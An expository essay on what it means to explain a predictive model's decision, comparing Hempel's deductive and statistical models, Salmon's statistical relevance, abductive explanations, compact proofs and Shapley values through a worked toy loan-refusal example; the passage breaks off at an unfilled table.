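# When a predictive model's decision counts as explained

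## What has to be explained when a model decides

A predictive model is a computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something nobody has yet observed, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Banks, employers and hospitals act on these estimates, and people who lose out often want to know why. Whether an answer explains the decision depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers have disagreed about that since antiquity. The modern debate dates from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and no theory since then has won general acceptance. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dispute extends to technical methods for explaining models, because each method rests on assumptions about what an explanation is, and those assumptions affect what a user may conclude from the result.

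### A rule that nobody wrote

Some early programs were fairly easy to question. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes MYCIN, which applied explicit rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. Doctors could query both its advice and the reasoning behind it.

Most current models contain no such list of rules, because their developers specify only how the program learns. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes the steps of supervised learning, the standard approach to prediction tasks like lending. Developers gather past cases, each with its inputs (such as an applicant's income and payment record) and its known outcome (whether that person repaid). An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the function from inputs to predicted outcomes makes few errors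 on those cases. The developers then test the function on cases they held back from training.

Anyone can follow a short decision tree, but a neural network is harder to follow. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a non-linear function. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, sees no chance of a human following them from input to output. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that scientists may know every parameter and still be unable to match the activity of the neurons to features they recognise in the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this difficulty to training, which optimises for prediction, so nothing ties the output to variables a person could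 reason with.

Recent work suggests that single neurons may be readable, though until recently many researchers thought they were not, because one neuron can be active on several unrelated inputs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons are legible, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually took changes to many neurons, so even if each neuron is readable, an explanation has to combine many of them.

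### A loan model with nothing hidden

A model's opacity can hide a more basic disagreement, which is easiest to see in a model small enough to write out in full. A hypothetical lender's model receives three yes/no flags for each applicant: low income (L), missed payment (M) and high-default postcode (P). It returns "refuse" exactly when L and M are both present, and does not use P.

Half of all applicants have low income. In every income and postcode group, 40% of applicants have a missed payment. Low-income applicants are more likely to have the postcode flag (80%, compared with 20% of the rest). The figures below are per 1,000 applicants.

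| Low income (L) | Missed payment (M) | High-default postcode (P) | Applicants per 1,000 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 160 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 240 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 60 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 40 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 160 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 60 | approve |
| no | no | no | 240 | approve |

The refusal rate is 20% overall, 32% among people with the postcode flag and 8% among people without it, although the model never uses the postcode. One applicant has all three flags. The lender follows the model and refuses her, and she asks why.

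### What explanation methods return

Developers usually try to explain opaque models with post-hoc methods, which they apply after training. A local method explains one output for one input, such as this applicant's refusal. A global method describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. The table above is a complete global account of the loan model, and every local fact about the outputs follows from it. Räz notes that, in general, a full global explanation would make separate explanations of single cases superfluous. People resort to local explanations because most models' functions are too complex to grasp as a whole.

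Post-hoc methods fall into four main families:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known methods of this kind.
- A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or near one input. (LIME belongs here too, since it gets its scores from a local surrogate.)
- A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. Usually an algorithm searches for the most similar input that flips the output.
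- Work on internal circuits opens the network up. Anthropic (2025) describes a two-step approach: researchers identify features, the interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations, and then trace the circuits through which those features interact. This is the main business of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks by way of their parts.

Faithfulness is how closely any of these explanations matches what the model computes. A surrogate can reproduce most of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. For example, the rule "refuse when M and P are both present" agrees with the loan model on 920 of every 1,000 applicants, including the one who is asking, but it uses a postcode that the model ignores. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on such approximations as a fundamental limitation of post-hoc methods, one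 that experiments on a network's internal components only partly remove.

That seems too strong as a blanket verdict. Molnar observes that counterfactual explanations faithfully reflect the model's raw predictions, whereas attributions are a kind of model placed on top of the first. But there may be more than one faithful explanation to choose from, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary. In the loan model, for example, "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" and "you would have got it with a higher income" are both true.

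### Four questions in one

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Hempel and Oppenheim's definitions, in which the explanandum is a sentence "describing the phenomenon to be explained" and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. An explanans needs more than true sentences, since a field guide can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything a biologist would want explained about the species.

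Räz starts from the rough idea that an explanation answers a why-question, then shows that such a question can have several meanings. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, and not somebody else, ate it, or why he chose the apple over the pie. "Why did the lender refuse me?" has at least four readings.

The applicant may want to know why the model gave this output. The explanation must then account for one refusal, usually in contrast with an approval from the same model. It draws on her flags and the rule that connects them to the output.

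She may instead be asking why the model has this rule, which combines a low income with a missed payment, when a rule based only on missed payments was just as easy to write down. The answer lies in the training data, the optimisation procedure and the developers' choices. Räz thinks that looking only at nearby inputs hides this question, because it treats the model as fixed and considers only how the person should change, when the better question may be whether the lender should use a different model. Räz also warns against inferring that people who ask only about outputs have no use for a model's inner workings. The model and its training can be part of the explanation even when the question is only about an output.

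On another reading, she doubts that the rule reflects a real pattern in which people with both flags default more often. She cannot check this from the table, which records refusals but not repayments. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) separates a narrow view of explainable AI, which concerns how the model works, from a broad one, which also covers the real-world patterns behind the model's success. In one of its cases, from particle physics, researchers statistically removed information about certain physical quantities from the data, and a network's performance collapsed. The researchers learned what information the network was using, but not how it used it.

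Finally, she may be asking whether the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats this as a comparison among three decisions. The normatively correct decision matches the fact the lender cares about, so it approves exactly those who would repay. Because lenders cannot observe that fact in advance, they settle for a threshold of acceptable risk. The epistemically correct decision approves an applicant when the true probability of repayment, given her true features, exceeds that threshold. The actual decision applies the threshold to the model's estimate of that probability, based on whatever features the lender has on file.

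A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender's threshold is 70% and that 60% of people with both a low income and a missed payment would repay. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for the 120 of the 200 people refused in every 1,000 who would have repaid. If this applicant's missed payment is a clerical error, the lender may have made an epistemic mistake in her case too. "Correct" here means only correct by the lender's own principles, which someone else may reject.

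### Sorting the demands by their use

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts requests for explanation by what the asker hopes to change. The taxonomy has two axes, one running from particular outputs to general behaviour and the other from the model's mechanism to its social setting. For the loan model, the four resulting kinds are as follows.

| | Mechanism | Social setting |
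|---|---|---|
| Particular | Diagnostic: which flags and which steps produced this refusal | Explication: an account of the refusal that this applicant can follow |
| General | Expectation: what the model will do across applicants, for example that it never uses the postcode | Role: whether a lender should use such a model, and under what supervision |

Each kind has its own test of success, and Yao denies that any of them can replace the others, though they do depend on one another. An explication may satisfy the applicant completely and still misdescribe the model, so it must be based on an accurate diagnosis. Yao compares diagnostic methods to an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves part of the flight's history, while investigators must still examine the crew, the maintenance and the operating rules. On this view, "AI Model Diagnostics" would be a more honest name for much of what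 is now called explanation.

The table only loosely matches the applicant's four questions. It has no cell specifically for whether the rule tracks repayment, and explication adds a requirement about the listener that none of her questions contains.

### Explaining, understanding and justifying

That demand about the listener marks the difference between explanation and understanding. Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation. Beisbart and Räz report that many philosophers of science have abandoned this view, and that some now take understanding to involve abilities such as anticipating what a theory implies without deriving it in full. Boge and Mosig use scurvy to illustrate the practical side of understanding. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, yet the remedy kept failing for more than a hundred years, partly because people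 boiled the juice or stored it in copper. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, doctors could make sense of the failures and manufacturers could produce a cheap synthetic cure.

Räz holds that an explanation must be both grounded in fact and understandable to people, and that these requirements conflict. A full history of an output, including all the training data and every parameter, would be true, but nobody could understand it. Simplifying that history makes it easier to understand but less accurate. Philosophers call the requirement that whatever explains must be true "factivity".

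Justifying a decision, or the use of a model, means giving reasons that make it defensible, which is different from explaining it. In ordinary English, people can "explain" a decision by defending it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of scientific explanation were never meant to cover that use. The loan model's rule, for example, fully explains the refusal but leaves open whether anyone should lend by that rule. Beisbart and Räz suggest that people who claim a right to explanation mostly want justification, though they add that giving the reasons for a decision requires some explanation of it.

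Two further aims, recourse and contestability, are also often called explanation. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision in future. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it overturned. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by the person's attitude, since someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and someone contesting it does not.

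### The rival answers

Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from true premises that include a general law. Wesley Salmon's statistical-relevance model explains an event by the factors that change its probability. For James Woodward, an explanation identifies which interventions would have changed the outcome. Carl Craver and other mechanists explain an outcome by describing the parts and activities that produced it. Henk de Regt and others make understanding central to explanation and treat it as a practical ability. Some writers on automated decisions think that a refused applicant needs reasons that justify the refusal, whatever she learns about its causes.

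Courts and the people who oversee advanced AI both have to choose among these answers. European data-protection law entitles people to certain information about automated decisions, and courts have to decide how much, as the EU's Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute over an automated credit assessment. Overseers of advanced AI have to judge how a system will behave in situations nobody has yet observed.

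## Explanation as derivation from general rules

In Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), explaining an event means deriving it from true premises that include a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law must also be essential, meaning the deduction would fail without it. For example, an astronomer can derive a future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity.

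Hempel thought that such a derivation brings understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected". The generalisation it uses must be a law, not merely true. In Hempel's examples, "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if true, does not explain why any one member is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from such accidental generalisations, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

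Hempel added the inductive-statistical model for laws that only give probabilities. Suppose most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones, who had the infection, took penicillin and recovered. The statistical law and the facts about Jones's infection and treatment together explain the recovery, but only if the probability of recovery is high. If fewer than half of such patients recovered, Hempel's model would offer no explanation for those who did.

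| | Deductive-nomological | Inductive-statistical |
|---|---|---|
| General premises | Laws without exceptions | Statistical laws: the probability of G, given F, is r (where r is high) |
| Particular premises | The facts of the case | The facts of the case, such as that this case is F |
| Link to the conclusion | Deduction | Inductive support of strength r |
| Conclusion | The event occurred | This case is G |

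The loan model gives a short derivation of the first kind:

1. For every applicant, the model returns "refuse" exactly when the applicant has both a low income and a missed payment.
2. This applicant has a low income and a missed payment.
3. Therefore the model returns "refuse" for her.

If we add the premise that the lender always follows the model, we can also derive the lender's refusal. The only doubt is whether one lender's rule can count as a law.

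Someone who had seen only the lender's records could offer a statistical explanation instead. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 have both a missed payment and the postcode flag, as she does, and the lender refuses 160 of those 200, or 80%. That probability is arguably high enough for Hempel, but the explanation cites her postcode, which the model never uses. The 80% figure also depends on leaving out her income, since the lender refuses everyone with a low income and a missed payment, wherever they live.

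### Why size might not matter

The derivation is easy to accept when the rule fits on one line. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that it works just as well for a neural network of any size. Their example is an 18-layer network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained on 41,479 mammograms to grade the density of breast tissue. In clinical use, its grades matched those of expert radiologists 90% of the time. To explain why the network graded one image as dense, one deduces the grade by arithmetic from the numbers that encode the image, the network's architecture and all its weights, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class.

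Erasmus and colleagues defend this with what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. If an event follows from one law and some facts, replacing that law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly entail it makes the argument harder to follow, but the argument is still valid and its premises are still true and lawlike. Hempel's conditions set no limit on length. Erasmus and colleagues argue the same for the inductive-statistical model and for two causal accounts, including the mechanistic one.

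If they are right, people who speak of a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability have misnamed the problem. A complex network costs people understanding, which depends partly on who is trying to understand. As Erasmus and colleagues put it, "you can explain things you cannot understand". Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as working on one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. There are several ways to do this:

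- One can cover fewer cases. A network that has learned to compute absolute values simply returns its input when the input is positive. Likewise, if one considers only low-income applicants, the loan model's rule shrinks to "refuse exactly when there is a missed payment".
- One can approximate the network with a surrogate model.
- One can keep the premises and the conclusion and look for a shorter deduction. Mathematicians might want this for the proof that four colours suffice for any map, which relies on a computer for some of its steps.

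This seems to be a useful clarification. A lender that has the model's weights cannot truthfully say that nothing entails the refusal, though it may have no derivation a person could follow. But the thesis is about what happens when an explanation grows. It does not establish that a calculation from weights was an explanation in the first place, and the main objections concern that point.

### Whether weights are laws, and whether anyone can check them

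In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that a trained network contains nothing Hempel would have called a law. Hempel required laws to be general in form and excluded statements that only summarise a finite set of particular facts. According to Páez, a description of a network is such a summary because it lists the value of each weight.

That is right about the list of weights, but the list can go among the particular facts instead of serving as the law. The general premise is then a rule for what any network with this architecture returns for any weights and any input, with no mention of a particular model or lender. A strict follower of Hempel could still object that this premise is mathematics and not a law of nature. But the same strictness would rule out much accepted science. Mendel's law of segregation has exceptions, and economists explain behaviour with principles of rational choice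 that also fall short of the usual standards for laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers count such generalisations as laws anyway, while others conclude that explanations do not need laws. On either view, the loan model's rule can serve as the general premise in an explanation.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights. Training can produce many different sets of weights with about the same accuracy. Some sets are exactly equivalent, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. Páez concludes that nobody can tell which of these models produced a given output, so nobody can know that the explanation is true.

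This objection fails when the weights are on file. It relies on the problem statisticians call identifiability, which concerns what someone can infer about a model's parameters from data. The lender doesn't need to infer them, because its computer reads them from storage every time it scores an applicant. An auditor with the same file can enter this applicant's record and check that the calculation ends in "refuse". The refusal also follows from any equivalent list of weights, such as one with two neurons swapped.

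The objection is stronger for people who do not have the weights. An applicant or outside researcher who sees only outputs cannot tell which weights produced them, and even the lender may not know if it has retrained the model and deleted the old version. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the weights and prompt determine only each word's probability. If the operator has recorded the random numbers, the output can again be deduced. Otherwise the explanation can only be statistical, and Hempel's requirement that an explanation make its outcome highly probable leaves unlikely outputs unexplained.

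Páez is more convincing about statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical model to explain a network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and data. But Hempel meant the model for single events, and Páez points out that a law such as "this network nearly always recognises cats" amounts to saying that the network passed its tests. Páez also has separate objections to the mechanistic account. He would rather judge methods by whether they help people understand a system than by whether they explain it.

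### Whether a good explanation has to unify

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that complexity doesn't matter under Hempel's conditions but replies that it does under Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory. Kitcher also treats explanations as deductions, but he judges them as a set. The best set uses a few patterns of argument repeatedly to reach a wide range of conclusions. Newton's laws, for instance, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the rise of the tides. The patterns must also tightly restrict what can fill their blanks, since otherwise a bare logical form such as "if p then q; p; therefore q" would unify everything.

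The mammogram network does badly by this standard. Deriving one of its outputs requires an enormous number of premises about weights, and the network's conclusions are all about pictures of breast tissue. Prasetya infers that, on Kitcher's account, complexity does make outputs less explainable and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They add that machine learning has its own unifying patterns. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is part of the analysis of many different systems, and the mammogram network's architecture can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

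Neither answer is fully satisfying. Unificationists added their requirement to Hempel's conditions partly to exclude deductions that meet those conditions but explain nothing. If belonging to any somewhat unified set were enough, those deductions would count as explanations again. The point about gradient descent concerns how networks in general come to work, but the applicant wants to know why this network returned "refuse" for her.

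### The postcode that did nothing

The best-known deduction of this useless kind comes from Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. In Henry Kyburg's version, a witch has hexed some table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this salt will dissolve, although the hex has nothing to do with it.

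The loan model allows the same trick:

1. The model returns "refuse" for every applicant who has a low income, a missed payment and the high-default postcode.
2. This applicant has all three.
3. Therefore the model returns "refuse" for her.

The general premise holds for all 160 such applicants in every 1,000, and the conclusion depends on it. This derivation therefore meets Hempel's conditions just as well as the earlier one, even though the model ignores the postcode. An applicant who accepted this explanation might think moving house would help.

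Erasmus and colleagues say of the salt example that adding a remark about hexed salt to a sound explanation makes it worse without defeating it. They also say that "all and only hexed salt dissolves" cannot explain anything because it is false. But they leave out the troublesome case, "all hexed salt dissolves", which is true and is enough for the deduction by itself. The three-flag premise about the loan model is also enough by itself.

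They also say that this kind of irrelevance is not a concern in highly accurate networks, which seems wrong for single outputs. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. The weights on its outgoing connections are then multiplied by zero, so they could have had any value without affecting the result. A derivation that lists every weight includes these without marking them as irrelevant.

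Unification handles the loan example better. The three-flag rule covers 160 of the 200 refusals and needs a second rule for the 40 low-income applicants with a missed payment who live elsewhere. The two-flag rule alone covers all 200.

### Keeping only what the conclusion needs

A more direct repair is to remove every fact about the applicant that the deduction doesn't need. Computer scientists who work on formal explanation call the result an abductive explanation. It is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee.

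For the refused applicant, the search starts with all three flags and tries dropping them one at a time. It drops the postcode because the model's output is "refuse" for either value of that flag. It keeps the low income and the missed payment because, if either were dropped, the remaining facts would also fit people whom the model approves. The resulting explanation is "low income and missed payment", the two facts the rule uses.

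An output can have more than one minimal sufficient explanation. The model approves an applicant who has neither a low income nor a missed payment, and either absence alone guarantees approval. Each is therefore a minimal sufficient explanation, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them.

Finding a sufficient set that cannot shrink further takes only n checks for n features, but each check can be slow because it must show that no input with the same fixed values gets a different output. If 40 yes/no features can vary, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. Software can usually avoid testing them one by one, and the check is fast for a decision tree. For neural networks in general, the check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder.

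Anchors, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, avoids much of this computation by giving up certainty. It searches for a short rule under which the model's output stays the same in a chosen share of sampled cases, such as 95%, and it only needs to be able to run the model.

If a rule no longer has to hold with certainty, it can again include the irrelevant feature. Suppose that the samples preserve the link between income and postcode in the loan data. The lender then refuses 80% of people with both a missed payment and the postcode flag, 50% of those with a missed payment and 32% of those with the flag. With a threshold of 80%, the rule "missed payment and high-default postcode" passes. It is also minimal, because neither condition passes alone, yet it cites a postcode that the model does not use as an input. The rule would fail a 95% threshold,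 and it would fail the 80% threshold if the samples drew income independently of postcode.

### What a shorter proof shows

Removing facts that the derivation doesn't use shortens the explanation of one output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies derivations about a whole model and tests whether people who understand a network can prove things about it in fewer steps.

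Researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, which are few enough to test in full. The researchers examined the networks' internal workings and found that each network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number that gets the most attention.

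Gross and colleagues then devised 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Each proof combines a general theorem, which holds for any weights, with a calculation from the stored weights of one network. This answers Páez's complaint about laws, because the theorem is general and the weights are among the particular facts. Where the researchers don't understand parts of the network, the proof assumes that those parts lower its accuracy as much as they could. The researchers estimated a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to compute it.

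| Proof strategy | What it relies on | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running the network on every input | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Splitting the network into its separate paths | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also using how attention grows with a number's size | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without one refinement | The same, but with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

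The cubic proof saves so much work because it has to check only certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. A theorem about these networks shows that if a network is right on those inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers.

A brute-force proof is a valid derivation, but running it teaches nothing about how the network finds the largest number. It is also close to a summary of particular instances, which Hempel refused to call a law. Erasmus and colleagues would presumably call it an explanation without understanding. Compact proofs partly measure what is missing by showing how short a proof can get before the accuracy it establishes drops sharply. Length means little by itself, since an empty proof establishes only that accuracy is at least zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a survey of standards for judging explanations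 of networks, similarly treats the compact-proof method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, and notes a trade-off between them.

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs left less of the network unexplained. They measured this by the number of free parameters that someone would still have to fill in by observation, which fell from 2^30 for brute force to about 2^13 for the sub-cubic proofs. Part of this correlation seems to come from the measure itself, because the brute-force figure equals the number of possible inputs times the number of possible answers, and the length of the proof also depends on those two numbers.

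Their comparison of proofs of equal length is better evidence. Some sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly true of every network but truer of some than others. The more closely a network fit this simplification, the higher the accuracy the researchers could prove for it. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks.

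The main obstacle was small errors with no evident pattern. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network separately, the combined error stayed small, but their proofs had to assume the errors added up in the worst possible way, so the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't add up this way in practice. One alternative is to settle for estimates of the typical case, which is related to the mathematical kind of explanation that ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, funded the project). Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

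Later work has extended the approach, but not yet to large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a family of abstract rules for combining elements. A more detailed account of how those networks work gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. People had to write all these proofs by hand, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general method for turning a crosscoder's description of a network into a proof. A crosscoder is a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features.

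The recipe gives informative bounds for single layers but not yet for a whole model, even a story-writing model with about 33 million parameters. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In standard crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised the share to 60%, and it still reproduced the network's activity almost as well.

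Researchers often explain a layer of a language model using a more readable stand-in. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute a guaranteed limit on how far the two can differ when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the gap grew in the later layers. Retraining one stand-in to suit the proof cut the guaranteed limit by about 90%, but they could still prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would survive the change of wording. This may be because GPT-2 is itself unstable, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time. The verification software cannot yet handle a full language model, so these guarantees hold one layer at a time.

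## Explanation as statistical relevance

Wesley Salmon concluded from the birth control example that explanations are not arguments, because an irrelevant premise leaves a deduction valid but makes an explanation defective. In the statistical-relevance model, which Salmon published in 1971, an explanation is information about which factors change the probability of the outcome. The outcome does not have to follow from this information.

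Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome E if

P(E | A, C) ≠ P(E | A)

A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome E within a group A if E is more or less common among members of A who have C than in A as a whole. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pill, so the pill is irrelevant and is left out of the explanation. The pill is relevant among women because it lowers their probability of pregnancy.

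This simple sense of relevance is too broad. It includes the postcode flag, which the model ignores, because the lender refuses 32% of applicants with the flag and 8% of the rest. The link disappears when we compare people with the same income. Among low-income applicants, the lender refuses 40% with or without the flag, and among the others it refuses nobody. Philosophers say that income "screens off" the postcode from refusal, meaning that once we know an applicant's income, the postcode does not change the probability of refusal. Missed payments alone do not screen off the postcode. Among people with a missed payment, the lender refuses 80% of those with the flag and 20% of those without it.

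Salmon dealt with screening off by requiring a homogeneous partition, which divides the whole population into cells that don't overlap. The probability of the outcome must differ between any two cells, and no further factor may split a cell into parts with different probabilities. For the loan model, the cells are "low income and missed payment" (200 applicants per 1,000, all refused) and everyone else (800, none refused). Splitting the first cell by postcode would give groups of 160 and 40 with the same refusal rate, so the partition leaves postcode out.

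The explanation of the applicant's refusal then consists of the overall refusal rate (20%), the two cells with their refusal rates (100% and 0%), and the fact that she belongs to the first cell. The three-flag derivation met Hempel's conditions but fails Salmon's. Approvals get a vaguer explanation because the second cell combines people without a missed payment, people without a low income, and people without either.

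### Explaining what was unlikely

Salmon also dropped Hempel's requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. Suppose half of all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a penicillin-resistant strain do. In Salmon's model, the same information explains the recovery of one of these untreated patients, whether it is quick or slow.

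On Salmon's account, we can understand an unlikely result as well as a likely one, which he admitted many people would find odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning. If a process is truly random, as physicists usually take radioactive decay to be, nothing distinguishes the atoms that decay from those that don't. Someone who has the right partition therefore has all the information there is, whichever result occurs.

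The argument depends on the cells being truly homogeneous, which is a demanding condition outside physics. In the invented figures used earlier, 60% of people with a low income and a missed payment would repay. If the lender approved one of them and she defaulted, Hempel's model could not explain the default, since its probability was only 40%. Under Salmon's model, the 40% would help explain the default, but only if no other factor mattered, and a lost job or an illness surely would. The random numbers used to choose a language model's words are a similar factor in its output. The encyclopedia raises the more radical doubt that statistical theories may explain only why outcomes have the probabilities they have, and not the individual outcomes.

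### From partitions to deep networks

The loan model's cells are easy to find, but nobody could list by hand the cells for a network that takes thousands of pixels as input. *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) offers a way to connect Salmon's idea to such networks by proving that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics.

A statistic is any function of the data. It is sufficient for a target if someone who knows its value learns nothing more about the target from the full data. It is minimal if it also keeps no more detail than sufficiency requires, so that one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. These terms correspond fairly directly to Salmon's definition, with each value of the statistic picking out one cell. Sufficiency means that no further detail splits a cell into parts with different probabilities, and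 minimality means that no two cells share the same probabilities. For the loan model's output, the minimal sufficient statistic is whether the person has both a low income and a missed payment.

The link to deep learning runs through the information bottleneck, a theory on which a network squeezes its input X into an internal representation T that keeps what matters for predicting the target Y. In the usual formulation, the best T minimises

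I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how heavily losing predictive information is penalized. When β is very large, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. Smaller values allow a rougher summary. According to this theory, deep networks implicitly solve such a problem, which would mean they sort inputs into something like Salmon's cells.

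Räz's equivalence gives Salmon's notion an exact counterpart in statistics, but ordinary training does not use the formula above, so whether a particular network compresses its input this way is an empirical question. The theory also explains something different from what the applicant wants explained. In a later chapter, Räz describes it as a way to explain a network's overall function, especially its success on new cases, in terms of the model and its optimisation procedure. Y is normally the true label in the data, which for a lender is whether the borrower repaid. The cells would therefore group people by how likely they are to repay, whatever the model decides about them.

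If the target is instead the model's own output, the partition becomes trivial, because any model that always gives the same answer to the same input has a homogeneous partition into the inputs it refuses and the inputs it approves. The loan model's partition is illuminating because a short phrase describes the first cell. For a large network, the only available description might be the network itself, and Salmon's definition does not require a shorter one. Räz calls the resulting notion of explanation "general, mathematical, and sub-causal", which seems a fair description of its reach.

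### Dividing a refusal among the flags

Practitioners more often measure relevance with scores. The most popular scores come from a 1953 proposal by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to predictive models in 2017 under the name SHAP. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and noting how much each revelation changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which one could reveal them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for feature j as

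Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features other than j, and d is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. The value function v(J) is the expected output for someone who knows only the values of the features in J.

The difficulty lies in v, which can average over the unknown flags in two common ways. Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown flags from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from people who share the known flags. With "refuse" as 1 and "approve" as 0, the expected outputs for the refused applicant are as follows.

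| Flags known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| M | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| L and M | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L and P | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| M and P | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three flags can be revealed in six orders. In the interventional column, revealing her low income adds 0.20 in the three orders where her missed payment is still unknown and 0.50 in the three where it is known. The average is 0.35. In the conditional column, the postcode adds 0.12 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.30 in the one where only the missed payment precedes it, and nothing in the three where her income is already known. The average is 0.54 divided by 6, or 0.09.

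| Flag | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
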